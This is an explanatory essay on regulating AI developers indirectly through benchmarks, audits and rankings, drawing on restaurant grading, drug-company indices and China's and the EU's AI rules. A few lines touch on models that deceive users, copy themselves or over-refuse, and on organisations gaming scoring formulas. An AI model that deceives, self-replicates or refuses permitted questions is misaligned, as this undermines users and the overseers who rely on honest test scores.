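# Indirect regulation of AI developers through safety benchmarks and audit scores

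## What does it mean to regulate a company through a number?

Metric-based regulation steers companies by attaching consequences to a measured number instead of prescribing their methods. The number can be an emission rate, an accident count, a test score or an auditor's rating. The consequence can be a fine or a lost licence, or it can be how customers, courts, insurers or the company's own managers respond to the number. Regulation that relies on these responses is called indirect regulation. Environmental and workplace agencies have used measured limits for decades. Legislators and standard-setters are now extending the method to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

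A legislature that worries a chatbot will help people commit crimes could regulate how the model is trained. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings steer further training. A developer that uses the technique complies even if its model still helps people commit crimes. The legislature could instead let the developer choose its own methods but require it to measure how often its model gives criminal help, and then to file that failure rate with an agency, publish it, or keep it below a set limit.

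Rules that require a company to file a rate, publish it or keep it under a cap differ considerably in force. Only officials see a filed rate, while customers and rivals can also see a published one. A cap sets a threshold for the rate, which is a value at which a duty, permission or restriction begins.

### The tests and the documents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A hypothetical benchmark for the case above might contain 1,000 requests for help with a crime and count every useful answer as a failure. A model that gives 30 useful answers has a failure rate of 3%. Because every model is tested on the same requests, people can compare failure rates between companies, or between this year's model and last year's.

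Evaluation is a broader term than benchmark and covers any structured test of a model. Besides benchmarks, it includes attacks by experts who spend days trying to get a model to answer requests it normally refuses, and trials with human users. In a user trial, researchers might give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a difficult task. These trials cost far more than a benchmark, and their results are harder to reduce to one number.

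In an audit, an auditor examines a company's systems or claims against stated criteria and issues an opinion or a rating. The auditor might rerun the benchmark, check whether the published 3% matches the company's own logs, or check whether the staff who ran the test had the authority to delay a release.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving the developer's own test results and safety judgements. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. For example, the company might commit to restricting who may use a model that reaches a certain level of skill at breaking into computers. The system card reports where a particular model falls against the framework's thresholds. When the developer also runs the tests, the figures are self-produced measurements, meaning that the regulated company generates them about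 itself. Outside groups sometimes combine many such indicators into a safety grade, a single published mark for a company or a model.

### From a measurement to a change in conduct

Every scheme of this kind depends on a chain of five links: a property people care about, a measurement of it, a report, someone who acts on the report, and a change in what the company does. Meat inspection in the United States has all five, and Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe how the government rebuilt it in 1996. Inspectors had relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, a poor way to find microbes. The new rules moved much of the work to the plants. Each plant has to find the points in its process where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each, take readings and keep records. When a reading breaches the limit, the plant has to trace the cause, correct it and keep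 the affected meat off the market. Inspectors can read the records and take their own samples.

The property here is that the meat does not make people ill. The readings are the measurement, and the records are the report. Plant staff act first, backed by inspectors, and the correction is the resulting change in conduct.

Any link can fail, and with AI the measurement often fails first to capture the property it is meant to measure. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, discuss a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training tested whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens, and reports of the exercise contributed to proposals to license or ban such models. But policy needs to consider how much danger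 a chatbot adds, and Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia yielded substantially similar pointers. Their comparison covers the chatbots of 2023 and doesn't show how much danger later ones add. For a chatbot from any year, counting dangerous answers doesn't measure added risk unless someone also finds out what the same person could have learned elsewhere.

Under Massachusetts's Toxic Use Reduction Act, companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace them through their plants and write a plan for using less, which a state-authorised planner must certify. The state deliberately stopped there. Coglianese and Lazer note that companies need not carry out the plan and that the public may not see it, so neighbours and customers cannot act on its contents. Any reduction therefore depends on the company's own managers, who may find savings they would not have thought worth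 looking for if the law had not made them do the sums.

So schemes differ in who defines the measure, who takes it, and who acts on it. Whoever defines the measure can decide whether a company breaks the law, even if its model stays the same. In the invented benchmark, the model had a failure rate of 3%. Suppose the rule changes so that a request counts as a failure if any one of ten tries gets a useful answer. If each try has an independent 3% chance, the same model now fails on 1 − 0.97¹⁰ of the requests, or about 26%. With a legal limit of 5%, the company would comply under the old rule but not under the new one.

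The government's role in regulating companies through numbers varies widely. Coglianese and Lazer mention limits on workers' exposure to hazardous chemicals, where the government does most of the regulatory work itself. At the other extreme, Mehrpouya and Samiolo's *Regulating by ranking?* describes the Access to Medicine Index, a ranking of drug companies that no government runs.

| Scheme | Who defines the measure? | Who takes it? | Who acts on it? |
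|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on workers' exposure to a chemical | The government | Inspectors, or the employer under their supervision | The government, through penalties |
| Control-point readings in a meat plant | The plant, following a federal procedure | The plant | Plant staff, then federal inspectors |
| Access to Medicine Index | A Dutch foundation, after consulting industry, campaigners, investors and others | The foundation's analysts, using information about the companies | Managers who care about the company's reputation |
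| System card for an AI model | The developer | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | The developer, and any customer or official who reads it |

The meat plant and the AI developer have similar entries in the two middle columns. But an inspector can enter the plant, open its records and take a sample, and a system card on its own doesn't give anyone the right to do the same at an AI developer.

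### Where benchmarks and audits fit among the types of regulation

Scholars of regulation commonly sort rules by the stage at which government steps in. In Coglianese and Lazer's version, a company plans, acts and produces outputs, which include harms as well as goods. Technology-based rules, now more often called prescriptive, govern the acting stage, for example by requiring a particular filter or training method. Performance-based rules set an output that the company must reach or avoid and leave the method open. Management-based rules, such as the meat rules, apply to planning. The company has to study its own hazards, write procedures against them and check that they work, but the government does not specify the equipment or the result.

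Coglianese and Lazer argue that the type of rule that suits an industry depends on two conditions. If companies are similar and their technology is stable, the government can identify a good method and require everyone to use it. If the government can cheaply measure the output, or something closely correlated with it, it can set a performance standard and let each company find the least costly way to meet it. When neither condition holds, both approaches become unattractive, and Coglianese and Lazer see the best case for management-based rules.

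A benchmark with a pass mark is a performance standard, and Coglianese and Lazer put safety tests for cars and consumer products in the same class. Performance standards suit AI less well. A factory's emissions are very nearly the harm itself, whereas a benchmark score records how a model behaved in a test and is a proxy for harm only to the extent that the two are correlated. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) doubt that any uniform test could be such a proxy for AI as a whole. They point out that an AI-assisted brake can take the same test as any other brake because everyone knows what a brake is for. A general-purpose model drafts letters, writes software and does research, and its possible harms vary as much as its uses. In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), they reject one-size-fits-all prescriptive rules for such models on similar grounds. They would have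 the law require companies to manage their own risks under continuous human oversight, which is the "leash" in *Leashes, not guardrails*.

Their argument is strong against a single score for "safety". It is weaker against a test for one named danger, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, because the regulator then knows which harm the number is supposed to measure. A regulator can also set strict rules for the test while leaving developers more freedom elsewhere. For example, another of Schuett and colleagues' sample rules would require developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities under a detailed, set protocol, without prescribing how to train them.

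A bare duty to test and publish is harder to categorize, and Coglianese and Lazer classify it by its purpose. If the purpose is to inform the public, disclosure is the goal, and the government still has to choose how to secure it. If the purpose is to make managers notice the harm their company does, disclosure is an elementary form of management-based regulation. Audits fit most naturally with management-based rules, because a regulator who cannot observe the result wants someone to confirm that the company follows its plan. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has experimented with using private auditors, including insurers' engineers, to check how chemical plants manage the risk of accidents. But audits can serve any of the three types of regulation, because an auditor can also take or check a measurement such as an emissions figure or a benchmark score.

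### Governing at a distance

Sociologists and accounting scholars described this style of rule long before anyone proposed it for AI. In *Political Power beyond the State*, Rose and Miller (1992) argue that liberal governments rule largely "at a distance". These governments influence how people and firms calculate while leaving them formally free. One of their examples is France under Louis XIV, whose minister Colbert introduced an ordinance in 1673 to regulate merchants' accounting. Textbooks explained how to comply, and large enquiries brought information from the provinces to the central government. Accounts of this kind let officials learn about trade they could not have observed directly.

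Rose and Miller go further, arguing that getting people to record and count things is "itself a kind of government of them", since people who keep figures start to ask where they stand and where they ought to stand. On this view, a developer that must compute a failure rate for every model has begun to change before any official sees the result, which is also the hope behind the Massachusetts law. This account of the mechanism is plausible, but it is not evidence that the mechanism works, and Rose and Miller say that their approach does without causal explanation.

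Michael Power's *The Audit Society* examines what happens when checking becomes an industry. From the early 1980s, Britain and North America added medical, environmental, technology, teaching, quality and value-for-money audits to the financial audit. Power links this growth to political demands for accountability. His subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, hints at the worry that an audit can satisfy those demands even if the auditors learn nothing from it.

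Mehrpouya and Samiolo (2016), in *Performance measurement in global governance*, use the term "regulatory ranking" for a ranking intended to fill a gap left by both regulation and the market by making companies compete. The organization that produces the ranking doesn't need the power to fine anyone, but it does need comparable information from companies that keep their records in different ways, and an audience whose opinion makes a low rank embarrassing. It also has to decide what to count. Mehrpouya and Samiolo's *Regulating by ranking?* shows how analysts use the scoring to quietly settle a dispute that the interested parties could not settle in open discussion.

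### Why regulators of AI reach for numbers

Regulating through a number is attractive partly because methods change faster than rules. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A rule about a training technique is likely to have these problems, but a limit on the failure rate can still apply after developers stop using the technique.

A rule on method can also fail from the start. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI systems. A model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, which correlate with race. A regulator who measured the decisions themselves could detect discrimination whichever variable produced it, but would first have to define fairness. Guha and colleagues point out that fairness has several technical definitions, some of them in tension.

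Regulators also lack staff and access. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that an agency will be better at judging a company's practices than at specifying them in detail. They propose starting with broad principles under close oversight, urgently building up the agencies, and making the rules more specific over time. A reported number looks attractive to an agency in this position because it comes from outside the agency, is short, and can be compared with last year's by an official who doesn't know how the developer trained the model.

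Regulating through a number spares an agency less technical work than it appears to. Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if the agency has the technical capacity to identify the information it needs and verify what it receives, and they find no technical consensus on the standards that should define trustworthy AI. Coglianese and Lazer likewise hold that every performance standard depends on effective government monitoring. An agency with too few engineers to write a rule on training probably has too few to check a failure rate, and its easiest course is to accept the company's own figure. Although the company knows its model best, Coglianese and Lazer observe that companies in general lack the motivation to pay for social goals or to reveal what they know about the effects of their own behaviour.

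## How does a score change what a company does?

Customers, investors, rivals, courts, government buyers and a company's own managers can all act on its score. They differ in what they can give the company or take from it, and in how closely they examine the score. Most of the evidence comes from industries other than AI where outsiders have published scores for long enough to leave a record.

### Buyers and investors

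Buyers move their spending from companies that score badly to companies that score well. They can do so only if they see the score when they choose and could not easily find out the same information themselves. Restaurant hygiene scores meet both conditions, because diners rarely see the kitchen but do see a card in the window when they arrive.

Inspectors in Los Angeles County had scored restaurants for years without diners seeing the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county's supervisors voted to put grade cards in restaurant windows. An inspector starts at 100 and deducts set amounts, such as five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. From January 1998 a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. If the score was below 70, the card showed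 the number instead of a letter.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 of these restaurants from 1996 to 1998, using inspection results and confidential sales-tax records. The average score rose from about 75 to 90. About ten points of that rise came from two changes to the scoring rules, and Jin and Leslie attribute about 4.4 points to compulsory cards. Crediting the cards with the whole rise would overstate their effect more than threefold.

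Diners responded to the cards. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. When restaurants had to display their cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For the average restaurant in the sample, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule, and until they did, their restaurants could choose whether to display the card. Scores also rose under voluntary display, by 3.25 points, although Jin and Leslie caution that owners may have been preparing for compulsory display. Later evidence from Maricopa County, Arizona, is less encouraging about leaving the choice to the company. Bederson, Jin and colleagues, in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58% of inspections there led to a posted grade. The best A restaurants were less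 likely to post than weaker A restaurants, apparently because not posting can signal confidence. A customer who sees no grade therefore can't tell whether the restaurant is excellent or is hiding a poor grade.

Scores might also rise because inspectors become more lenient, rather than because kitchens become cleaner. To check, Jin and Leslie used hospital records from 1995 to 1999 to compare Los Angeles with the rest of California, and admissions for food-related illness with admissions for other digestive disorders. They estimated that compulsory cards had cut foodborne hospitalisations by 20%, which became the best-known result in the literature on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader's *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited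 the result in 61% of the adoption debates it could identify.

Ho and colleagues had meant to build on the finding with a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and its county. While designing it, they discovered that foodborne hospitalisations vary so much by chance that the trial would struggle to detect even a 20% fall. To find out why Los Angeles had looked so different, they extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added decades of illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file by law. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch, and was fading just as the grade cards appeared. In 1998 reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

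Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model on the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had, but the model still produced an effect of about the same size. The original model had also assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions would follow the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

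Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They still find a pronounced decline compared with central and northern California, but concede that it is not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, the comparison that accounts for the outbreak. Ho and colleagues report in the working-paper version of their critique that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects, so the cards may still have affected health. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue or offer evidence against them. Los Angeles is therefore good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade and that scores then go up, but it is still unknown whether fewer people fell ill.

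Buyers respond to how a score is presented as well as to its content. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study run with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut them by a further 9%, although the information was already public. Scores have worked less well in some other markets. Among the studies that Ho and colleagues review, one found that few patients shifted towards better-rated nursing homes, and another concluded that report cards on heart surgery reduced welfare because hospitals became choosier about patients.

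Investors act on a score by buying or selling shares, or by pressing managers at meetings. They respond readily to credit ratings, which concern the chance of getting their money back. They have less reason to act on a score for social conduct unless they expect bad conduct to cost the company money. Institutional investors managing about €900 billion signed a statement welcoming the first Access to Medicine Index in 2008, and the group later grew to about thirty investors managing $5.3 trillion. Those totals include everything the signatories manage, so they don't show how much money moved because of a company's rank.

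### Comparison with rivals

Managers may care about a ranking even if their customers never read it. Wim Leereveld, a Dutch entrepreneur who had a long career in pharmaceutical marketing, noticed that drug companies constantly compare themselves with one another. He thought a ranking could use that habit to benefit the public, and the foundation he set up has published the Access to Medicine Index roughly every two years since 2008. It ranks 20 of the world's largest drug companies by what they do to get medicines to people in low- and middle-income countries. A high rank improves a company's reputation with recruits, governments and shareholders, and companies that rank low have to explain why.

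*Corporate accountability in global health governance* (Milsom, Dumont-Leblond and McCoy, 2024) describes the scoring in the 2022 edition. The foundation's analysts gave each company a mark from 0 to 5 on 31 indicators, then combined the marks into a weighted overall score out of 5. Delivery of products, which includes pricing strategies, patents, licences and supply, made up 55% of the score. Research and development made up 30%, and the company's own governance of access 15%.

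Under the marking guide for "governance structures and incentives", a company scores 5 if a board member or board committee is directly responsible for access, and senior executives and local managers have objectives and incentives tied to it. It scores 3 if the board is responsible but no manager has an incentive, and 0 if neither the board nor any executive is responsible. GlaxoSmithKline came first in 2022 with 4.06, Johnson & Johnson second with 4.03, and Eli Lilly last with 1.79. Each governance indicator counts for 2.14% of the total, so moving from 3 to 5 on one of them adds about 0.04 to a company's overall score, more than the gap between first and second place.

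Only 8 of the 20 companies supplied data for the 2008 index, but the foundation ranked the others anyway. For the 2010 edition, 19 of the 20 research-based companies answered its request for information, and for the 2012, 2014 and 2016 editions every company did. The number that mentioned the index in their own sustainability reports grew from four in 2008 to ten in 2014. Some also asked the foundation how to improve. Gilead Sciences climbed from fifteenth to fourth place in 2010, partly by disclosing more. A company that stands still can fall in a ranking, though not against a fixed standard. AstraZeneca fell from seventh to sixteenth in 2012, mainly because it had advanced little while its rivals moved ahead.

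The foundation's head has said that the pressure led companies to be more open about their efforts, change some policies, and make board members or committees responsible for access. The 2022 index reported that, for the first time, all 20 companies had an access strategy with measurable objectives, and that 14 had access-related incentives for managers. The foundation says that since the index began, the number of research projects on priority diseases has doubled and more late-stage products have come with plans for access.

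Most of these facts come from the companies themselves. They fill in a survey, and the foundation's researchers check the answers against public sources and documents that the companies supply. Milsom and colleagues object that outsiders cannot repeat the scoring, because the foundation does not publish the data behind each mark. They also find many of the indicators easy to meet. A company could earn full marks on licensing by letting generic manufacturers make one relevant product, as long as the licence covered every country in the index and contained most of the recommended terms. For the indicator on training local manufacturers, a company could submit the projects most likely to score well. The foundation tends to change or remove indicators on which many companies score poorly, but Milsom and colleagues see no similar adjustment to those on which many score well.

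Their more serious objection is that the index has no direct indicator of access itself, such as whether patients can afford a medicine. Nobody has evaluated whether the index has improved access, and some of the changes in company policy could be due to other pressures, such as those from campaigners and non-profit drug developers. Milsom and colleagues fear that a mild ranking may even reduce the demand for binding regulation by making companies look responsible. The foundation declined their invitation to comment on the critique.

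In 2022 the index found evidence that all 20 companies had lobbied through industry associations for tighter patent protection or against governments' rights to override patents, and that only four supported those rights without reservation. But indicators on patents and licences carried little weight, so a company could do badly on them and still rank high. On the available evidence, the ranking got companies to answer questions and probably encouraged them to write strategies and give someone responsibility for access, but no one has yet shown that it got medicines to more patients.

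### Legal triggers, lawsuits and contracts

A legal trigger works even when no audience is interested in the score. Once a measurement crosses a threshold, officials must or may act, and the company can lose its permission to operate. Los Angeles County closes a restaurant that scores below 60% at two inspections in a row, whatever its customers think. Two inspectors must be able to repeat the measurement and get roughly the same result, because the company will contest any result that shuts it down. American fuel-economy standards, for instance, use tests on rollers that simulate the road, so that every manufacturer's cars face the same conditions.

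Triggers fail when nobody enforces them, and this failure can raise a company's score. The Access to Medicine Index gives full marks to a company with no adverse rulings or settlements for corruption, unethical marketing or similar misconduct in the past two years. Milsom and colleagues point out that many countries have little capacity to investigate drug companies or take them to court. A company may have a clean record in those countries only because nobody investigated it.

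Liability works more slowly. After an accident, an injured person's lawyers can use a poor score as evidence that the company knew of a danger or that its rivals took more care. A good score can help the defence. The company may have to pay damages, but only if somebody is hurt, traces the harm to the product and sues. Liability can also discourage testing, because a manager who is free to skip a test may do so if a bad result could end up in court. Lawsuits therefore work better when testing is required than when it is voluntary. If scores predict claims, an insurer can charge a company with a poor score a higher premium before anything goes wrong.

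A government can also influence developers as a customer. An agency that buys software can require a minimum score or a recent audit in the contract, without waiting for a new law, and a supplier that falls short loses the sale. The agency has little influence over a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. It also has less influence if it needs the product so badly that it waives the requirement.

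### Change inside the company

Outside pressure has to reach the people who do the work, usually through a target, a budget, a named person or a new set of records. Drug companies that answered the access survey had to assemble information on their projects and products for comparison with rivals. An executive whose bonus depends on access will also ask for those figures between surveys. Massachusetts's law on toxic chemicals relies on the same process.

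*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, describes how much American law schools changed in response to the annual rankings of *U.S. News & World Report*. No law required the schools to respond, and many deans thought the rankings a poor measure of legal education. But applicants and employers read them, so a fall in rank had consequences that deans could not ignore. Espeland and Sauder found that schools moved resources towards whatever the ranking counted, redefined people's jobs and looked for ways to game the formula. Schools used scholarship money to attract applicants with high admission-test scores. Careers staff spent time tracking down graduates to record them as employed. Some schools steered applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes, which the magazine did not then include in its calculation.

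Some of this effort could have helped students, since a careers office that follows up its graduates may learn which ones need a job. Steering an applicant into a part-time programme to protect an average helps only the school. Both kinds of work took staff time and raised the number, and the ranking formula did not distinguish between them.

Internal change is also easy to fake or do half-heartedly. The top mark for access governance goes to a company with the right committee and the right incentives, but Milsom and colleagues note that the mark does not depend on how much attention the committee pays or whether access improves. An executive who has a target but no authority to delay a product or spend money to meet it will produce little besides reports. An assessor who wants to know whether a score has changed a company would learn more by asking which decisions came out differently than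 by asking who is in charge.

### Sliding rewards and pass marks

The size of the incentive depends on how the reward varies with the score. A sliding reward pays a little for every improvement. A pass mark pays everything at one point. Suppose that passing is worth 10, in whatever units the company cares about, and that a company's measured score varies around its expected score by chance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the company's expected score is d points from the line, one more point of expected score is worth

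10 × φ(d/5) ÷ 5

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The table compares this with a sliding reward that pays 0.10 for each point, so that a full 100 points would also earn 10.

| Expected score | Chance of passing | Value of one more point with a pass mark | Value of one more point with a sliding reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points below the line | 0.003% | 0.0003 | 0.10 |
| 10 points below | 2.3% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
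| 5 points below | 16% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| At the line | 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 10 points above | 97.7% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

For the same prize, a pass mark gives a company scoring right at the line eight times as much incentive to improve as a sliding reward, which grows with the score. More than about ten points above or below the line, the sliding reward gives the stronger incentive. Under a pass mark, a company twenty points from the line in either direction gains almost nothing from a small improvement.

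Companies can also improve by a lot at once. If each point costs 0.30, a company 20 points below the line could gain 27 points for 8.1. It would then be 7 points above the line, with an expected prize of about 9.2, so the improvement is worth making. A company 30 points below would have to spend 11.1 to reach the same score, and it does better to stay where it is. When the line is far away, a company therefore either improves enough to pass it or doesn't improve at all. A more accurate test doesn't help the companies that are far behind either. If the noise fell from 5 points to 1, an extra point would be worth about 4 to a company at the line but practically nothing to one ten points below it.

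Los Angeles's restaurant grade cards worked as a series of pass marks. The difference between an A and a B came to about 5% of revenue, or roughly $13,000 a year for an average restaurant, and could depend on the single point between 89 and 90. A restaurant that went from 90 to 91 gained nothing, because the card showed only the letter. Jin and Leslie found that the distribution of scores was smooth before the cards but afterward had a large spike at exactly 90 and a smaller one at 80. They think it more plausible that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short than that restaurants cleaned up just enough to reach an A. A pass mark puts pressure on inspectors as well as companies, especially when a score is close to the mark.

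A regulator that wants to encourage improvement should therefore set the threshold slightly above the current scores of most companies it hopes to influence, and raise it in announced steps as they pass. If companies' scores are widely spread, several thresholds will reach more of them than one. The county's system had grade boundaries at 90, 80 and 70 and a closure rule at 60, so few restaurants were far from a score that would change their grade or close them. A reward that rises gradually with the score can also reach companies at different levels, and less depends on any single point, though customers find a letter easier to read than a number.

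Some lines are meant to keep dangerous models from being released. If a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon is too dangerous to release, the regulator should base the line on that danger, even if every company is far from that line. Such a line may do little to encourage gradual improvement, but it can still stop a release. The table only gives a reason not to rely on one line for both purposes.

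### What makes a score effective, and whether AI benchmarks could be

A score changes what a company does only if someone with some power over the company uses it. *Numbers in regulatory intermediation* (Mehrpouya and Samiolo, 2019), a study of the Access to Medicine Index, concludes that companies comply with a ranking that has no official mandate only if powerful groups take it up. The user must also see real differences between companies and trust that a higher score reflects better conduct, not a more lenient marker or a new scoring rule. A higher score must be worth more to the company than it costs to achieve, and genuine improvement must be the cheapest way to achieve it. The law schools met all these conditions except the last, and their behaviour changed a great deal, though not always for the better.

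Advocates of AI safety benchmarks hope to start the same kind of competition. *Race to the Top*, an essay on benchmarks for AI safety, argues that they would give researchers a professional reason to work on safety and would help regulators and auditors develop their methods. It also warns that the field will probably produce too few good benchmarks unless somebody sets out to build them. The hope has some basis, because developers already compete for places on capability leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and they advertise the results. They might also compete on a trusted public score for how often a model deceives its users, or flatters them instead of correcting them, much as official fuel-economy figures gave carmakers something to advertise.

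How well this works depends on who suffers the harm. Diners avoid a restaurant with a C because they could get food poisoning themselves. A company choosing a model to handle its accounts has a similar reason to care whether the model invents figures. Flattery is a harder case, since some users enjoy it and might prefer the model with the worse score. And a customer who wants help with spreadsheets loses nothing if the same model would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers. However good the benchmark, competition for customers will put little pressure on developers to reduce that risk unless a law, a court, an insurer or a large buyer penalizes them for it.

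## Which AI rules already attach consequences to a measurement?

Chinese regulators expect a public chatbot to reach fixed pass rates in a safety test. The company usually runs the first test itself. No Western law on general-purpose models sets a comparable pass rate. The European Union uses a numerical threshold to decide which models face extra duties, and American states mostly require developers to publish documents or, in Illinois, to undergo an audit.

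### China's pass rates

China's rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public. The Library of Congress (2023) explains that under Article 17, services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment. Providers of these services must also file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures themselves don't set a pass mark for the assessment.

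In February 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set numerical requirements in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The document calls for each provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions cover 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order, from inciting people to subvert the state to spreading pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest include trade secrets, privacy, defamation and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

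The provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and people check the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The provider then repeats the test with a keyword search and with a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. The model must reach 90% each time.

Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses to answer. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and the second contains questions it should answer. The provider draws at least 300 questions from each, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second. The second bank includes questions on China's political system, history and culture, where a cautious developer would be tempted to make the model refuse everything. A model that refused every question would fail this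 bank despite scoring 100% on the first.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It keeps these figures but gives them different weight. The 90% rate is in the main body, while the size of the question banks and the two refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". On refusals, the main body requires only that models refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. The standard is recommended, not compulsory, as the "T" in its number indicates, but it supports the filing process and officials can use it as a reference, so providers have good reason to follow it. Some of the companies whose models are measured helped draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek.

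A sample of 1,000 questions can separate models that differ by only a few points. If the questions count as independent draws, a model that gives clean answers 92% of the time has about a 99% chance of reaching the 90% mark, while one that does so 88% of the time has about a 3% chance. But the mark applies to all 31 risks together. A provider with 2,000 questions needs only 20 questions about answers that endanger someone's physical or mental health, so a model could fail all 20 and lose just one percentage point across the whole bank.

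The provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the work in-house, TC260-003 requires the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part to sign the report. The provider submits the report when it files. If it misses a requirement, it must explain why and describe how it plans to comply. The report's overall conclusion then becomes "partially met", which is not an automatic bar to launch under TC260-003.

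The regulator decides whether the service can launch, and observers have disagreed about how much control this involves. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes the scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers' view that many companies merely register their assessments. Another scholar, Matt Sheehan, describes officials withholding acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process, and their accounts fit Sheehan's view better. Companies gave officials test accounts before launch. Officials, or agencies working for them, tried the model, and the company adjusted it until the testers were satisfied. A company could not formally fail, but the testing and adjustment could go on for a long time.

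Those interviews took place between April and June 2024, and the lawyers sometimes contradicted one another about a procedure that kept changing. Their accounts still suggest that a 90% score is enough for the regulator to consider a company's submission, and that the regulator then decides based on its own tests. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group that translated the national standard, notes that it is unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

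The process has not kept many services off the market. By August 2024 the regulator had accepted 190 models. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's announcement on filed generative AI services (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on filed models. Each application must display its model's name and filing number, so users can see that the service went through the process but not how it scored. As Bit Wise points out, the authorities publish only successful filings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models the test has kept back or changed.

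China's pass rates measure only whether a chatbot produces forbidden content in ordinary use. Under TC260-003, providers should also watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to create biological weapons, but the document sets no test or pass rate for any of these dangers. A chatbot could therefore meet every pass rate and still be able to help a skilled attacker.

### The European Union's compute threshold

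The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold, not a pass mark, for the computation used to train a general-purpose model. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The model is then classed as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The July 2026 consolidation of the Act on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still has the 10²⁵ figure.

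Developers can estimate the total before they start training. A common approximation multiplies the number of a model's parameters, the adjustable values that it learns, by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

operations, just over the line. This early warning is a large part of the appeal. Benchmark scores arrive only once there is a model to test, and two laboratories can get different scores from the same model.

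The threshold uses computation only as a proxy. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that it is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that the models in this class may change as technology and society do. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require it to base that argument on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

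The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the class, using the criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024). These cover the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, reach in the European market and the number of registered users. The law presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. It sets no such figure for benchmarks, so officials can take a score into account, but no score is decisive by itself.

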